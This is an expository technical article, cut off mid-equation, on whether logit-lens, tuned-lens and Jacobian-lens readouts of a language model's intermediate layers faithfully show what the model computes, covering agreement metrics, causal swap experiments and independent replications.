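# Faithfulness of Lens Readouts: Do Decoded Intermediate Layers Show What a Language Model Computes?

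## What is a lens readout, and what would make it faithful?

A lens is a method for turning a language model's internal state, partway through its computation, into a probability distribution over words. The model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and before producing each token it runs through dozens of layers of arithmetic. The intermediate results are long vectors of numbers that people can't read directly. A lens readout is the distribution decoded from the vector at one layer and one position in the text. Researchers usually display readouts as a grid of layers by tokens, with the top-ranked word in each cell.

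These grids are easy to make, and people have cited them as evidence that a model works out an unstated fact on the way to its answer, or that a multilingual model passes through English while writing Chinese. These arguments hold only if the words in the grid reflect information the model uses. But a decoder can also produce plausible words by itself, and the grid looks the same in both cases.

### The residual stream and the unembedding

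Current language models are almost all transformers. At each token position a transformer keeps one vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to; its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state. To give a sense of scale, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026), in *MicroLens*, work with a small open model from Google, Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers and 2,560 numbers in each vector. Within a layer, an attention module brings in information from earlier positions and a second module, the multi-layer perceptron, transforms what is already at the position. Both write their results back by addition. If $h_\ell$ is the hidden state entering layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is everything that layer computes, then

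$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell).$$

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), applies this rule layer by layer to show that the state at any layer equals the input token's vector plus everything the layers have written up to that point. A layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its opposite.

Two fixed operations turn the last state into a prediction. Normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary word, then gives every word a score, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Because the layers only add, the model's output $p$ is an exact function of any earlier state and the updates that follow it:

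$$p = \text{softmax}\Big(W_U\,\text{norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k \ge \ell} F_k(h_k)\Big)\Big).$$

This depends on each layer normalising its own copy of the input and leaving the stream itself unchanged, as layers do in most leading models. All three lenses keep the normalisation and the unembedding from this formula, but each replaces the sum with something different.

### Three ways to decode an intermediate state

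Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, trace the idea to the logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. The researcher applied the unembedding of OpenAI's GPT-2 to the states at each of its layers and found that the resulting distributions moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. The logit lens gave poor results on several other model families, including GPT-Neo and BLOOM, so Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens to fix this. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) added the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed it at the AI company Anthropic and ran it mainly on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5.

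The logit lens deletes the sum and trains nothing:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

The logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if every remaining layer added zero. Belrose and colleagues point out that zero is an arbitrary choice. If the later layers add something large on average, the model may rely on that average as a constant, and leaving it out gives the unembedding a vector unlike those it normally receives. Using the lens also assumes that a direction in the residual stream means the same thing at layer 5 as at the final layer. They also found that the statistics of hidden states differ more between layers that are further apart. In Pythia 12B, an open research model, layer 4 introduces two dimensions with such high variance that they dominate the rest.

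The tuned lens adds an affine map for each layer, the translator, which consists of a matrix $A_\ell$ and a bias vector $b_\ell$:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

The bias stands in for the missing later updates with a learned constant, and the matrix re-expresses the state in the coordinates of the final layer. Belrose and colleagues start each translator as the identity, which makes it a logit lens, and then train it by distillation. The model itself stays frozen, and its own final distribution $p$ serves as the target:

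$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p \,\|\, \text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)\big)\big].$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and the average is over a large body of text. This approach assumes that the best affine prediction of the final output also describes the intermediate state fairly. This may not hold, because training rewards any way of predicting the output, including computations the model has not yet done at that layer.

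The J-lens replaces the remaining layers with an average derivative. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives that records how far each number in one vector moves when each number in another moves slightly. Gurnee and colleagues compute how a small change to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would shift the final state at that position and at every later position $t'$, then average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

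The average covers a thousand sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's training data. Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives back the logit lens. (In practice their default recipe stops one layer short of the top, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.)

Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over prompts because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a state's general tendency to make the model say a word with effects specific to that prompt, and they want only the general tendency. Averaging therefore loses effects that depend on context. The lens is also only a first-order approximation to a very nonlinear stack of layers, and its vocabulary consists of single tokens, so "photosynthesis" can appear only as the fragment "phot". But the average includes later positions, so the J-lens can pick up words that a state makes available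 for use later in the text, while the logit lens covers only the next token. Each lens also associates every word with a direction in the residual stream, which researchers can use to edit a state as well as decode it.

### One readout, layer by layer

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a prompt that takes the model through an unstated step, "Mars", to the answer "red". They number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100. The J-lens gives "color" first, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gives "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below layer 58 it gives fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gives "red" from layer 38 onward, with "Mars" lower in its list. In the last few layers, all three converge on the next token.

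So the same hidden states look like a sequence of steps under one lens and like an answer settled early under another. Gurnee and colleagues chose this prompt and five others to illustrate the faults of the rival lenses, so it shows that the lenses can disagree but is little evidence of how often they do. The general pattern also appears outside Anthropic. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, ran a Gemma model on "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The J-lens ranked "spiders" first around layers 22 to 24 of 34, while "spider" appeared under the logit lens only after layer 26.

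Zahedi and colleagues print a fuller grid for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". These are some of the J-lens's top words at two of its tokens:

| Layer (of 34) | Top word at "Dallas" | Top word at "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Dallas | capitol |
| 20 | Dallas | city |
| 23 | Dallas | Illinois |
| 25 | Dallas | Texas |
| 27 | Dallas | Dallas |
| 30 | Texas | Dallas |
| 33 | , | Austin |

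Reading the right-hand column as city, Texas, Austin leaves out Illinois, which ranks first at layers 17, 21 and 23, and Dallas, which returns after Texas and stays for five layers. Anyone who already knows the answer will pick out the words that lead to it. *J-Space* makes the same point about its own spider example, where the list is convincing partly because the reader knows what should be there.

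Zahedi and colleagues looked at words ranked below the top one. At "is", Texas enters the J-lens's top five at layer 23 and Austin at layer 26, and the state comes before the capital in 92% of the 25 American questions of this kind that the model answers correctly. As a control, they tracked a wrong state borrowed from another question, which reached the top five for at most 16% of items at any layer. This rules out the lens listing states indiscriminately whenever the prompt mentions one, but it doesn't show whether the model uses Texas.

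### Presence, agreement and use

Someone who sees "Texas" in a cell may conclude any of three things, and they need separate evidence.

- **Presence**: the information is in the hidden state, so that some decoder can recover it.
- **Agreement**: the readout matches the model's final output, by KL divergence or by how often the two have the same top word.
- **Use**: later layers act on the information, so that changing it would change what the model does.

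Use requires presence, trivially, since no layer can act on what is not there. None of the other implications holds.

A lens can decode a word from a component of the model's state that has little effect on the current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 short passages in various languages without naming the language. With a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared among the top J-lens words whether the task was to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. They then swapped the state's components along the lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model's answer to the author question changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but its continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language name was about equally readable in every task, yet the swap barely affected continuation. The model must still represent the language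 somehow to keep writing in it, but the component that the lens decodes had little effect on continuation, and a reader couldn't have known this from the lens grid.

A lens can agree with the model's final output while using little information from the hidden state. In Gurnee and colleagues' comparison, the tuned lens predicts the final output better than the other two lenses at every depth, including the first third of the network, where no lens gives meaningful words. In those early layers, the tuned lens's trained matrix is close to the identity, and nearly all of its difference from the logit lens comes from its bias vector. When the researchers removed the bias, the two readouts became almost identical. The bias is the same for every input, and the part of the readout that varies with the hidden state is the same noise that the logit lens gives. The better score in those layers therefore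 reflects what the decoder learned in training.

A lens can also miss information that the model uses. Claude can continue a passage whose lines all break at about the same width, which requires keeping track of line length. Gurnee and colleagues found no number words in the J-lens readouts while Claude did this, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked Claude how long the line was, numbers appeared at twenty positions, Claude answered 46, and the same swap changed the answer to 65. The evidence that Claude uses line length in the line-break task is indirect, since it rests on Claude getting the breaks right.

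Zahedi and colleagues give a more direct example of a lens missing a word that the model uses. They gave Gemma antonym questions and replaced the word's whole hidden state with that of a different word from another prompt. This changed the answer to the other word's antonym 80% of the time, so the state carried the word and the model used it. Yet at layer 4 the J-lens ranked the word only about 200th at its own token, and for "comfortable" it gave formatting symbols as late as layer 12. Their explanation is that averaging over contexts keeps a word's consistent effects, and a word with many senses has few of these until the context makes clear which sense is meant. Consistent with this, words with more senses in WordNet, a dictionary database, ranked worse. The study tested only one model and words that fit in a single token.

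Zahedi and colleagues warn readers of lens grids about two problems that follow from these cases. A readable word may play no part in the computation, and a word that matters may be unreadable. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, describes both problems for the logit lens and adds that later layers may overwrite a word that ranks highest at layer 10. Both problems also occur with other tools and in image models. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) uses probes, which are small classifiers trained on hidden states, to study image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes recovered the count accurately from the parts of the state that represent the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, the probes recovered little, but replacing the same parts flipped the answer.

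In a faithful readout, the decoded word comes from the hidden state rather than from the decoder, and later layers act on what the word names. Agreement with the final output is easier to measure than either condition, but it doesn't establish them. Whether a word meets both conditions also depends on the layer and token. In the Dallas grid, Texas is in the J-lens's top five at the token "Dallas" from layer 6. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped one state for another at the city's token, at layer 21, the model gave the new state's capital for 92% of 40 pairs, and random edits never had this effect. Texas is just as readable at the later token "is", but the same swap there worked for at most 8% of pairs, and on the Dallas question itself it made the model answer "California".

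## What does agreement with the final output prove about a lens?

Agreement is the easiest property of a lens to measure because the reference is the model's own output. A researcher runs the model on ordinary text, decodes the hidden state at every layer, and compares each readout with the model's final output distribution. This requires no labels and no prior knowledge of what the model should be computing.

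### How researchers score agreement

The simplest score is top-1 match, the share of positions where the readout and the final output put the same word first. It leaves out everything below first place. The KL divergence uses the whole distribution. If $p_c$ is the final output in context $c$ and $q_c$ is the readout at some layer, the score is the average over contexts of

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_c \,\|\, q_c) = \sum_v p_c(v)\,\log_2 \frac{p_c(v)}{q_c(v)},$$

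where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and the base-2 logarithm gives a result in bits. The score is zero when the two distributions are identical. It has no upper limit, because a readout that gives almost no probability to a word the model might well say pays a very large penalty.

Perplexity compares the readout with the text. It depends on the probability the readout gives to the actual next token, and a perplexity of 20 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. Top-1 accuracy can also be measured against the text. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports this accuracy for a 12-layer model over 204,800 tokens. At the last layer, both lenses predict the next token correctly 39.0% of the time, which is the model's own accuracy. At layer 6, the logit lens is correct 10.8% of the time and the tuned lens 19.0%. Both lenses decode the same hidden states, so the 8.2-point difference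 comes from the decoder.

Belrose and colleagues gave models questions preceded by worked examples with wrong answers. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the tuned lens's readouts peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final one. On these prompts, the middle layers' disagreement with the output is the interesting result, and a lens that matched the output at every layer would miss it.

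The last score, bias, compares averages. Take the readout at one layer, average it over every position in a large body of text, and do the same for the final output:

$$\text{bias} = D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q), \qquad \bar p(v) = \mathbb{E}_c[p_c(v)], \quad \bar q(v) = \mathbb{E}_c[q_c(v)].$$

A biased lens gives some words too much probability overall and others too little, whatever the context.

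### The logit lens's bias

In 2023 Belrose and colleagues measured the bias of the logit lens on GPT-Neo-2.7B and found around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, they found 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. So at most layers, the logit lens distorts GPT-Neo's overall word frequencies roughly 600 to 700 times as much as replacing Pythia 12B with a model one seventy-fifth its size.

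"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" questions whether the prediction trajectory shows a model updating its beliefs. A rational agent can't expect its beliefs to move in a known direction, since it could just move them now. If the logit lens reliably underrates certain words at layer 10, someone who knew this could bet on those words at every position and profit on average. The trajectory then partly reflects the decoder's error shrinking. The tuned lens had much less of this bias on the same model.

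A large bias is strong evidence of disagreement. Averaging can't increase the divergence between two sets of distributions, so the bias is never larger than the average KL divergence, and a bias of 4 to 5 bits means an average divergence of at least 4 to 5 bits. But GPT-Neo was already known as a hard case for the logit lens, so this figure shouldn't be generalized to all models.

A readout that disagrees with the final output can still be accurate. In BLOOM and in OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, Belrose and colleagues found that the logit lens's top word was often the input token, the word the model had just read, in more than half the layers. The input token is a poor prediction of the next word, but the readout correctly identifies something in the hidden state.

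### A lens whose output never changes

Suppose a lens gives the same distribution $q$ for every hidden state. It reads nothing. How well can it agree with the model? Its average KL divergence splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_c \,\|\, q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_c \,\|\, \bar p)\big] + D_{\text{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, q).$$

To get this, write $\log(p_c/q)$ as $\log(p_c/\bar p) + \log(\bar p/q)$. The term $\log(\bar p/q)$ is the same in every context, so averaging over contexts replaces $p_c$ with $\bar p$ in front of it. Only the last part of the sum depends on $q$, and it is zero exactly when $q = \bar p$. The best constant lens therefore outputs the model's average distribution, and what it still pays is

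$$\mathbb{E}_c\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p_c \,\|\, \bar p)\big] = H(\bar p) - \mathbb{E}_c[H(p_c)] = I(\text{context};\ \text{next token}).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty in a distribution. $I$ is mutual information, which is how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the next token when that token is sampled from the model's output distribution. The constant lens also has zero bias, because its average is the model's average.

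A small example shows how good this can look. Take two equally common contexts and a vocabulary of two words. The model's output is (0.9, 0.1) in one context and (0.1, 0.9) in the other, so the average is (0.5, 0.5). The constant lens pays

$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

Now take a lens that names the right word in both contexts but with a confidence of 0.9999. It pays

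$$0.9\log_2\frac{0.9}{0.9999} + 0.1\log_2\frac{0.1}{0.0001} \approx 0.86 \text{ bits}.$$

By KL divergence, the lens that reads nothing wins. Here are both, with two further lenses for the same pair of contexts:

| Lens | Readouts in the two contexts | Average KL (bits) | Top-1 match | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.53 | chance | 0 |
| Right word at 0.9999 | (0.9999, 0.0001) and (0.0001, 0.9999) | 0.86 | 100% | 0 |
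| Right word at 0.99 | (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.21 | 100% | 0 |
| Outputs exchanged | (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) | 2.54 | 0% | 0 |

Nearly all of the overconfident lens's penalty comes from the unlikely word, which adds 0.1 × log₂ 1000, or about one bit. Lowering the lens's confidence to 0.99 reduces the score to 0.21 without changing any ranking. The lens in the last row has the worst KL divergence and never matches the top word, yet its readout identifies the context perfectly, and anyone who knew about the exchange could undo it. All four lenses have the same bias.

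A KL divergence below the mutual information still proves that a lens's readout varies with the hidden state in a way that tracks the output, because no constant lens can score that low. Computing the mutual information requires only the final outputs, which researchers already have if they measured KL divergence, so reporting it as a baseline takes little extra computation.

However, beating the baseline is a modest achievement. Before any layer has run, the state holds little more than the current token, which alone narrows down what comes next. At that point in the *Darkness Visible* model, the tuned lens predicted the next token correctly 3.5% of the time and the logit lens 0.7%.

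### When early readouts look like word frequencies

Some real readouts come close to the constant lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that in Claude's early layers, the tuned lens owes its advantage to a fixed bias vector. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied published tuned lenses to four open models reading Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked words were among the ten most frequent tokens in the corpus, such as determiners and prepositions, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. By the final layer, the model had replaced about 80% of those early top words.

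Gupta and colleagues interpret the common words as guesses that the model makes before it has gathered enough context. They point out that guessing the most frequent tokens is the best strategy when nothing is known about the text. A decoder also learns to do this when the state contains little information, so they checked whether the tuned lens itself had produced the pattern.

They found that the probability the lens gives to frequent words at each layer is comparable to the probability at the final layer. The constant lens would pass this check perfectly. They also retrained a lens while cutting the training updates from the most frequent token by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early readouts. This is better evidence because it rules out the possibility that the token dominates merely because it appeared so often in the lens's training. It doesn't show whether the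 guess comes from the hidden state or from the translator. Removing the translator's bias vector, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Claude, would test that more directly.

Their support for the tuned lens's middle-layer readouts is stronger, because it includes an experiment that doesn't measure agreement with the final output. They took the hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and inserted it, at the same layer, into the model's run on an exam question with options A to D. When they did this at early layers, the model still answered with a letter, but beyond a certain depth it answered "positive" or "negative". The tuned lens's readouts change at about the same depth, from a mixture of words to a list with the valid options at the top. The readouts therefore predicted how the model would respond to an edit, which agreement with the final output could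 not have shown.

Agreement scores also depend on the text. In the extreme case, a constant lens fitted to an encyclopaedia and one fitted to computer code give different words for the same hidden states. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) shows a weaker form of this in real lenses, which can give different tokens for identical states when only the fitting corpus differs.

### The J-lens agrees least

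Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens agrees best with the final output at every depth. The J-lens agrees worst through most of the network, where its KL divergence from the output is higher than even the logit lens's. They call the J-lens's low agreement "a feature rather than a defect".

There is a good argument for their view. An intermediate concept, by definition, doesn't appear in the answer, so top-1 match counts every cell where one ranks first as a miss. In the example about the colour of Mars, a lens loses points for showing "Mars" at a middle layer and gains them for showing "red". Barez and colleagues likewise describe the J-lens as a measure of how a state influences the model's output, so next-token agreement scores it on a task it was never meant for.

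But disagreeing with the output doesn't by itself count in a lens's favor, since random words also disagree with it, as do the J-lens's noisy readouts in Claude's early layers. The argument requires separate evidence that the disagreement contains something real.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that is a single token, and they counted how often that concept appears among a lens's top $k$ words at any layer, for a range of values of $k$. The J-lens recovered the most concepts on all six sets. Its margin over the logit lens was modest on multi-step facts and word associations and larger on multilingual prompts, order of operations, poetry and misspellings. The tuned lens did worse than both, and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token is a full stop or a line break. This ranking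 is the reverse of the ranking by agreement with the final output, where the tuned lens is first, the logit lens second and the J-lens last. The J-lens also did better in their tests of causal effect.

Anthropic's researchers wrote the prompts behind this reversal, and the evidence from outside is mixed. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, reviewed the work at Anthropic's invitation in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), and his team built new prompt sets for Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The multilingual and misspelling results replicated. The association scores looked poor, but Nanda counts them as a success because his data allowed only one correct word per prompt. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which he attributes to possible mistakes by his team or to a less capable model. He still finds the comparison of lenses persuasive. He suggests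 that the tuned lens agrees better because regression captures whatever usually accompanies a concept by the final layer, while a derivative captures only the effect of a tiny change to the state.

The ranking of lenses by agreement also varies with the model and the layer. *JLence*, an independent reimplementation of the J-lens, reports how often each lens's top word matches the model's (top-1 match) by depth for several open models. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the logit lens does as well as the J-lens or better in the middle layers. On Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 19, the J-lens matches 10.7% of the time and the logit lens 2.7%. On Gemma-2-9b, the J-lens matches 11% to 14% of the time at layers 19 to 26, against 6% to 8% for the logit lens, but the logit lens does better nearer the output. Anthropic's figures rank the J-lens last, but they don't strictly contradict these, because they come from a different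 model and use KL divergence, which can order the same pair of lenses differently from top-1 match. The *JLence* results do suggest it is too early to say which of these two lenses agrees better in general.

### The GPT-2 replication

In 2026 a self-described beginner, using an implementation written with AI help, compared the J-lens with the logit lens on the small (124 million parameters) and medium (355 million) versions of GPT-2. The main score was the rank each lens gave to the model's own top-ranked word on 60 held-out prompts. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested on the small model and at 22 of 23 on the medium one, and at the one exception the lenses differed by only one rank. On the small model, the logit lens's median rank for the model's top word stayed between 1 and 43. The J-lens's median rank was in the thousands at early layers and reached roughly 5 to 38 only in the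 last two.

The replicator tried several ways of rescuing the J-lens:

- Fitting it on 150 text sequences in place of 30 changed almost nothing. Anthropic found that ten were enough to beat the other lenses on its own tests, so a shortage of data probably isn't the explanation.
- Leaving the first 32 tokens of each sequence out of the average cut the J-lens's typical early-layer rank from 8,320 to 408, which was still far behind.
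- Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in the Jacobian made the J-lens better at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts this version produced only nine different top words, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

The result with the trimmed Jacobian is a practical example of the constant lens. Common tokens are often the right answer, so a lens that lists them for every input can get a respectable rank. The untrimmed lenses are also affected, because both add the same constant set of word scores in their last step. The replicator found that these scores correlate with the logarithm of word frequency (r = 0.656). At the first layer, subtracting them worsened the right word's rank from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. Much of what the lenses seemed to read from the state at that layer was therefore word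 frequency. After the subtraction, the J-lens was still worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

The next-token result agrees with Anthropic's claims, since Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens does. The logit lens also works reasonably well on GPT-2, as Belrose and colleagues note, so a correction for changing coordinates has less to fix in that model.

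A second score is less favorable to the J-lens. The replicator tested its predictions of the next five tokens from layer 9 of the small model, and it was behind by 8 to 9 nats at every distance (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On the medium model it was behind by 5.0 nats at the next token and about 7.3 at the fifth. The medium model's gap is smaller at every distance, contrary to the replicator's conclusion that the gap widens with scale. But it grows with distance, whereas one might expect the J-lens to do better on words further ahead, since it is meant to capture what a model may say later and its Jacobian averages over later positions. A score in nats also penalizes badly calibrated probabilities, as in the worked example, so some of the gap may come from overconfidence.

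The lens may also be fitted incorrectly. The notes to *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lenses that another person fitted to an open model, describe four wrong attempts that all gave plausible numbers. One mistake, using the state that enters a layer instead of the state that leaves it, produced a lens with a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the published version. The GPT-2 replicator checked that the derivatives were accurate and that the J-lens reduces to the logit lens when the Jacobian is the identity. Neither check would catch a wrong choice of layer or of positions to average over.

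So the replication is a reasonable warning against using the J-lens to forecast GPT-2's output. It doesn't test whether the J-lens finds intermediate concepts, because none of its prompts had a known one. *JLence* gives an example of how much these two abilities can differ. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, where the J-lens had no advantage in average agreement, the prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. The J-lens ranked "France" first at layer 6 and "Paris" between second and fourth at layers 7 to 13, while the logit lens ranked "Paris" between 173rd and 7,962nd in the middle of the network. This is one prompt, and both words are so closely tied to the Eiffel Tower that the readout may reflect association more than two steps of reasoning.

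## Can a trained translator supply information the model has not computed?

The tuned lens often shows a model's answer many layers before the logit lens does, but the translator may be supplying part of that answer itself. The translator is trained to match the model's final output, and one way to do that is to perform some of the later layers' computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a general text on such models, takes the earlier answers at face value when it concludes that factual information often emerges much earlier in the network than the logit lens suggests.

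Gurnee and colleagues say a lens is "skipping ahead" when it reports the model's eventual output at a layer where the model has not yet computed it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) repeats this criticism as a reason to prefer the J-lens. How serious the problem is depends on what a translator can add, which a basic theorem of information theory limits.

### What the theorem rules out

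Let $X$ be the input text, $h$ the hidden state at one layer and position, and $T(h)$ the readout of a tuned lens that has finished training. The readout depends on the input only through the state, so the data-processing inequality applies:

$$I(X;\,T(h)) \le I(X;\,h).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information. Processing a state can't add information about the input, including facts such as which planet a question concerns. If the state is the same for a question about Mars as for one about Earth, the readout is the same too, however well the translator was trained.

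This limit matters in practice because the translator takes input from only one position, while attention brings in information from earlier tokens layer by layer. If "Mars" has not yet reached the last token, a translator applied there can only output a guess at the planet.

But a translator can guess well because its weights store how often answers occur in its training text. Suppose the state records only that the question asks for a planet's colour, and that the answer to such questions in the training text is "red" 80% of the time. The translator can give "red" a probability of 0.8 for every planet and be right 80% of the time, although its readout contains no information about which planet the question is about.

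The theorem also places no limit on how much computation the decoder does. A state that holds 17 and 23 separately determines their product, so in the information-theoretic sense it already contains 391. A decoder that can multiply could report 391 at a layer where the model has not multiplied anything, without violating the theorem.

So a translator can add to a readout in three ways:

- Frequency: the bias vector is the same for every input, and it can raise common words everywhere.
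- Correlation: the matrix ties a feature in the state to words that usually go with it, such as a colour question to colour words.
- Computation: the matrix combines several features, such as "Mars" and "asks for a colour", and produces the answer that the later layers would have produced.

Changing one input to the computation distinguishes the last two cases. If Earth replaces Mars in the state, a translator that relies on correlation still outputs "red", while one that does the computation outputs "blue".

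### The defence of the translator

Belrose and colleagues train translators by distillation, which means the translators learn to match the model's own output distribution instead of the next words in the text. A decoder trained on true labels may learn information the model has not computed, a problem that researchers who use probes try to detect with control tasks. Distillation does not reward this. If the model's final prediction is "blue", the translator's training score does not improve when it predicts "red", even if "red" is correct.

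Distillation keeps the translator from supplying information that the whole model lacks, but it doesn't keep the translator from supplying information that the model has not computed by layer 10. The final output includes what the later layers contribute, so distillation rewards the translator for predicting those contributions.

A second defence is that the translator is small. It reuses the model's own unembedding, so each layer needs only a bias vector and a $d \times d$ matrix, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. A separate unembedding for each layer would need one row per vocabulary word, and the models Belrose and colleagues studied have vocabularies of about 50,000 to over 250,000 words. They also found that a new unembedding takes longer to train and often ends up with worse perplexity.

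Even a small translator can store a great many associations between features and words. For a model with 2,560 numbers in each state, like the Gemma model in the first section, its matrix has about 6.6 million entries per layer.

The more important restriction is that the map is affine. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses a tuned lens to score what individual attention modules write, and notes that the lens can't capture nonlinear composition. A module's contribution that points towards the answer only after a later multi-layer perceptron transforms it scores low with or without the tuned lens.

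A simple case shows why some steps are out of reach. Suppose the model should answer "yes" when exactly one of two conditions holds and "no" otherwise. Let $s(x, y)$ be the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", with $x$ and $y$ equal to 1 when their condition holds. The translator needs $s(1,0)$ and $s(0,1)$ to be positive and $s(0,0)$ and $s(1,1)$ to be negative. But for any affine function

$$s(1,0) + s(0,1) = s(0,0) + s(1,1),$$

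so no affine translator can do it. An "and" is different. The score $x + y - 1.5$ is positive only when both conditions hold, and it is affine. Recalling a fact often has this form, since it requires an entity and a relation, so the affine form does not protect against the kind of step in the Mars example.

Belrose and colleagues also tested whether a translator trained for one layer can decode the states of another. They call the resulting rise in cross-entropy (the average number of bits needed to encode the next token) the transfer penalty. In Pythia 12B the penalties were low, especially between neighbouring layers, and they tended to be lower when the covariances of the two layers' states were more similar (Spearman correlation −0.78). One would expect this if a translator mainly re-expresses states in new coordinates and those coordinates change slowly with depth.

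Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. They added at most 0.3 bits per byte of KL divergence on general text and showed no significant loss on a set of assistant conversations.

Transfer makes it unlikely that each translator has memorised something peculiar to its own layer, but it doesn't show whether a translator decodes an answer the model has already computed or completes the computation itself. A translator that derives "red" from the features "Mars" and "asks for a colour" would transfer just as well, provided the neighbouring layers represent those features in roughly the same directions. Belrose and colleagues' causal test, which compares the directions that the lens and the model rely on, addresses this question more directly.

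### Evidence that translators skip ahead

The evidence against the tuned lens comes mainly from Gurnee and colleagues, and it differs by depth. In the first third of Claude's layers, the directions that the logit lens and the tuned lens assign to the same word have a cosine similarity of around 0.9. As the first section described, the tuned lens's matrix is close to the identity in these layers and the lens's advantage comes from the bias vector, which is the frequency route or something very close to it.

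In Belrose and colleagues' recipe, every translator starts as the identity and trains for only 250 steps, so a matrix near the identity may be one that training barely changed. If Gurnee and colleagues used a similar recipe, their result shows what these translators do at early layers but doesn't rule out a better matrix.

In the middle layers, the matrix affects the readout, and the lens sometimes skips ahead to the model's output, as with the early "red" on the Mars prompt. It also skips ahead on other prompts, but to less informative outputs, such as the next letter of a protein sequence, or whitespace when the prompt is a poem or a face drawn in text characters. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the lens uses early signals to predict what kind of token the answer will be, then shows the most likely token of that kind, which is the correlation route. The intermediate words "Mars", "big"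 and "nine" still appear at some layers, but they rank below the output.

This crowding may be why the tuned lens came last on the six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts. The score, pass@k, is lenient because a concept only has to appear among a lens's top $k$ words at one layer. So when the tuned lens misses a concept, that concept is outside its top $k$ at every layer, including layers where the other lenses rank it near the top.

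A low pass@k is consistent with skipping ahead, but it could have other causes, such as a poor decoder that loses intermediate concepts. Because the tuned lens is the best of the three at predicting the output, a bias toward output words is a more likely explanation than general weakness.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that the readouts of the logit lens and J-lens converge between layers 62 and 92, while those of the tuned lens continue to differ from both. They take this as a sign that the tuned lens is still reporting the eventual output. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the J-lens reduces to the logit lens as the number of remaining layers shrinks, so the two must converge whether or not they are right.

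A better piece of evidence comes from another tool in the same work, the template lens, which they built to decode words of more than one token. For each of about 12,700 common words $w$, Claude wrote short passages for which $w$ was the natural next word, stopping just before it. The researchers averaged the hidden states at the ends of those passages to get a vector $\mu_w$, and then computed the direction

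$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

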